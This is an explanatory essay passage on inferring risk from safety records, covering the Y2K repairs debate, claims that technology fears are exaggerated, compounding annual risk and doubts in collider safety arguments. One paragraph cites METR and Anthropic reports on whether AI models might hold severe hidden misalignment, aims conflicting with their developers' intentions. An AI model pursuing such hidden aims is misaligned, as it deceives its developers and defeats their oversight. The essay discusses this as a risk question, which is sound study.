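The lucky company had about a 37% chance of a clean decade, and each of the others had 99%. A clean record is therefore about 2.7 times as likely under any of the other three explanations as under luck, but it is equally likely under all three. To tell those apart, an insurer would need other evidence, such as how many sailings each company cancelled and what happened to ships that sailed anyway.

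Real records usually have several causes, so a lack of catastrophes doesn't by itself show what prevented them. If an optimist infers that an unknown filter did, nobody can check whether that filter will still work next time without knowing what it is.

### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Engineers feared that this "millennium bug", or Y2K, would make power, banking and transport systems fail together at midnight on 1 January 2000. Government and businesses in the United States spent about $100 billion preparing for it, and estimates of worldwide spending range from $300 billion to $500 billion. People then reported hundreds of faults, but no serious disruption.

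According to the Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, supporters of the repairs took the quiet night as evidence that the money had been well spent, while sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin called the programme a wasteful policy failure. Both sides had expected a quiet night if they were right, so it barely favours either. Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, adds that repairs were safe to recommend because officials could credit them with any good outcome, whereas anyone who had advised waiting would have been blamed for a failure.

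The best evidence that the repairs mattered comes from tests in which engineers set a system's clock forward before fixing it. These tests come close to rerunning the date change without the repairs. *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, by the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017), collects many examples. When a Swedish utility tried it in 1998, the computers couldn't recognise the date and shut down a nuclear reactor. When Chrysler tried it at a car plant, the security system kept anybody from getting in or out. British officials found a fault that would have stopped the Rapier anti-aircraft missile from firing.

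Some faults also went uncorrected. A computer system used by nine British hospitals began miscalculating women's ages in January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Some who should have been classed as high-risk were told they needed no further testing.

Martyn Thomas had led the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K work, so he had a stake in the answer, but the test results don't depend on his opinion. They don't show how bad the consequences would have been. A reactor is supposed to shut down when its computers fail, so the Swedish test revealed an expensive fault rather than an imminent nuclear accident.

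Other tests had pointed towards a low hazard before midnight. The food company Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates, of which about 4%, or roughly three, had a fault. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), forecasters in late 1998 and early 1999 expected 2–3% of embedded chips (those built into other equipment) to fail. By the end of 1999, analysis of test results had cut the estimate to 0.001%.

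Quiggin's main evidence is that countries and businesses that did little to prepare for Y2K had no serious trouble. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem, and many small businesses were unprepared.

He also argues that 1999 had served as a test, because many organisations' financial year 2000 began then. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999 and 65% in 2000. Since nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, Quiggin put the best estimate for 2000 at zero. By the rule of three, however, seeing no critical failures in 1999 was compatible with an average of up to three that year and so, on Gartner's split, with five or six in 2000. Many organisations had also repaired their systems by then, so the test is weaker evidence of what would have happened without repairs.

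One defence of the programme is that the countries that did little had fewer computers to go wrong. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but finds it absurd for Italy. Italy also did spend money. Figures that Martyn Thomas quotes for 1999 come to about $195 per telephone line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. Italy made a much smaller effort than the United States, but its experience doesn't show what would have happened if it had done nothing.

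*If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, in The Conversation, gives another reply, that suppliers sent corrected software all over the world, so the unprepared benefited from other people's work. Quiggin answers that this doesn't fit the official story, in which somebody had to check vast numbers of individual devices. He also asks why Australia didn't wait and copy the others. But somebody had to go first, and the early starters paid for the development of automatic tools, which cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two in 1996 to a few cents later.

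Under-reporting also partly explains why Y2K seemed to pass quietly. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries reported no incidents to the international Y2K centre, although reliable news services had reported many incidents in those countries. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, said that many people were "simply embarrassed" (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). But people could not have hidden a national blackout the way they could hide a faulty payroll.

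The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) describes companies that skipped the work as "plain lucky". Luck could explain why one company avoided serious failure, but it can't easily explain why thousands did. If each company had an independent 10% chance of a serious failure, the chance that even 100 of them would all avoid one is about 1 in 38,000.

The evidence suggests that the reason Y2K caused few problems differs between systems. Repairs prevented real trouble in large, old systems that handled money or controlled machinery. Embedded chips mostly posed little hazard. Small businesses had faults, but these were easy to fix after they appeared. Surveys before the rollover found that over 70% of companies had already had a Y2K glitch, and the public had noticed almost none of these glitches. Quiggin is probably right that much of the money achieved little, but wrong if he means that everyone could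 have waited for faults to appear.

Whether the spending was reasonable at the time is a separate question. The Senate committee thought it was, given what it had heard in 1998 and early 1999, and a forecast that one chip in forty would fail justifies a large effort. That defence is much weaker for money spent on chips after the forecast collapsed.

The reason a program got through 2000 safely mattered to anyone who later relied on its record. One common repair, called windowing, kept two-digit years and made the program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Such a program would pass safely into 2000 but later read 2020 as 1920, so its owner could have cited twenty years without a date problem the night before it failed.

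### From older technologies to AI

The two camps in *How good is humanity at coordination?* disagreed about AI as well as nuclear weapons. In 2020, Shlegeris's side put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 40–80%, while the optimists put it at 1–10%. Different readings of history can't explain the whole gap. If Shah came to believe the peaceful record was just luck, he might raise his estimate from 10% to about 30%, which would multiply his odds by about 4. Reaching 60%, the middle of the pessimists' range, would require multiplying them by 13.5. Most of the remaining disagreement is presumably about AI itself.

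The nuclear record, too, is useful for judging another risk only to the extent that similar causes are at work in both. If fear of retaliation kept the peace, the record is little help in judging the risk of an AI accident, where there may be nobody to retaliate against. It is more relevant if the peace held because people are generally careful with technology that could kill them. Likewise, pessimists can treat the recklessness of Cold War officials as a guide to AI developers only if the same causes, such as rivalry and secrecy, affect both groups.

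Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and the investor Marc Andreessen draw on a much wider record to argue that people usually exaggerate the dangers of new technology, and so are probably exaggerating the dangers of AI. In a public debate in 2023, LeCun recalled that Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once believed train passengers wouldn't be able to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. Andreessen traced the fear of new technology back to the myth of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods.

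Critics answer that the list contains only technologies that turned out safe. It leaves out airships, some pesticides and the food additives that proved to cause cancer. This is a good objection to using the list as evidence. If half of 100 serious warnings in history had proved right, LeCun could still have filled his list from the other half.

But the objection doesn't show that his general claim is false. Most warnings about new technology may well have been exaggerated, and the critics chose airships as deliberately as he chose trains. To test the claim, somebody would have to collect the warnings before checking how each turned out. If 1 in 20 proved right, that would be a reasonable starting point for judging a new warning before considering the particular arguments for it. The warning about AI would then have a 5% chance of being right, which is within the optimists' own range and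 not reassuring when the warning is about human extinction.

As with Y2K, such a count would include some fears that didn't come true only because people acted on them. The Conversation points out that opponents of climate policy and vaccination already cite Y2K as a false alarm raised by experts. A warning can also be right that something is dangerous but wrong about how. People were wrong to fear that train passengers would be unable to breathe, but some passengers did die in crashes before railways had better brakes and signals.

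It also matters whether AI resembles the technologies on the list. In the same debate, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued that it doesn't, because an AI could design and produce improved copies of itself. LeCun replied that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier. The prediction was premature then, but that would be evidence about today's systems only if they still lacked the ability that the old computers lacked.

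Records of particular AI systems raise the same difficulty over a few months instead of centuries. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged the risk of catastrophe from the AI company's models to be low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. That reason will no longer hold as those capabilities grow. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one of several reasons to think that its newer ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with their developers' intentions. One limitation it lists is that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

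### Small risks that add up

Even a record that does carry over may not justify leaving things as they are. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, each year has a 99% chance of passing safely, but the chance of at least one war in a century is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

This assumes that the risk is known to be 1% and stays there. Someone who thinks it equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% also has an average estimate of 1% for next year, but her estimate for the century is only about 47%, because safe early years would make the lower risk more likely. Uncertainty of this kind makes the long-run estimate lower than the one the simple formula gives, though still very large.

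Suppose that a measure such as taking missiles off alert would halve a known risk of nuclear war of 1% a year. The chance of war over a century would fall from 63% to 39%. If a war would kill a billion people, the measure would save five million lives on average in its first year. Yet in 199 years out of 200 it would make no visible difference, and its opponents could say each year that nothing would have happened anyway. Even a century of peace would be only 1.7 times as likely if the measure had worked as if it had not.

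Whether a measure is worth taking therefore depends on its cost, the size of the possible disaster and how much the measure reduces the risk, not on whether disaster is likely this year. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) states the principle that a low probability is enough to demand action when the stakes are very high, and compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings about Challenger.

An obvious objection is that the principle would let anybody block anything by describing a terrible enough disaster. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging", after a thief who promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over the wallet. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". That is a fair reply if good arguments support those probabilities, because neither a large probability nor a very small one is credible just because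 somebody has claimed it.

### When the estimate depends on an argument

Nobody can establish a risk of one in a billion from experience, so such figures always come from an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this can matter. A safety report gives only the risk if its own argument is sound. Call that figure $r$, the chance that the argument is flawed $f$, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed $c$. The risk that people should care about is

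$$(1-f)\,r + f\,c$$

In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so her estimate should be about a thousand times the report's. Almost all of the risk comes from the chance that the report is flawed.

The same calculation could have helped with the space shuttle. Someone who was 99% sure that the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was right, and otherwise accepted the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, should have put the risk at about 1 in 9,000 per flight. Small doubts matter much less for moderate estimates. A 1 in 1,000 chance that an estimate of 10% is flawed hardly changes it.

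Serious flaws in scientific papers are more common than one in a billion. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Calculations can be wrong even when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It reached 15 because of reactions involving one form of lithium, which their model had left out, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

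Their main case is the particle collider. One safety analysis of an American collider, the RHIC, put the risk of destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%. The RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the analysis had left out observation selection effects.

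This example is less alarming than it sounds, because their corrected limit was lower still, below one in a trillion a year. A flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion. If Teruji Thomas is right that survivors can learn from survival, the original reasoning on this point may not have been a mistake. Either way, able physicists and philosophers have disagreed about a basic step in a safety argument, which is reason enough not to trust the precision of its estimate.

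The hardest number to estimate is $c$, the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues consider the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine near Geneva. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it bold to assume this without a further argument. But they don't show that the chance is higher, and most errors in a physics paper wouldn't make a disaster any more likely. Their method shows where a safety case needs more support, without showing that the collider was dangerous.

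Allowing for mistakes in the reasoning is most useful when the estimated risk is extremely low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, spoke of a probability of disaster below $10^{-40}$. Even if the reasoning had only a one in a billion chance of being wrong, and such an error carried only a one in a billion chance of disaster, the resulting risk would be $10^{-18}$. That is still negligible for most purposes, but it is $10^{22}$ times the quoted figure.

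Some readers worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the method to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, the 10% chance that it is right still raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

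Using several arguments can make a safety case more reliable. A 2008 study of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. It also argued that black holes stable enough to be dangerous would probably keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth. Finally, it argued that if black holes could be both stable and neutral, any that could quickly consume the Earth would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a billion. But the arguments aren't fully independent, because they rely on some of the same physics, and a mistake there could undermine them all.
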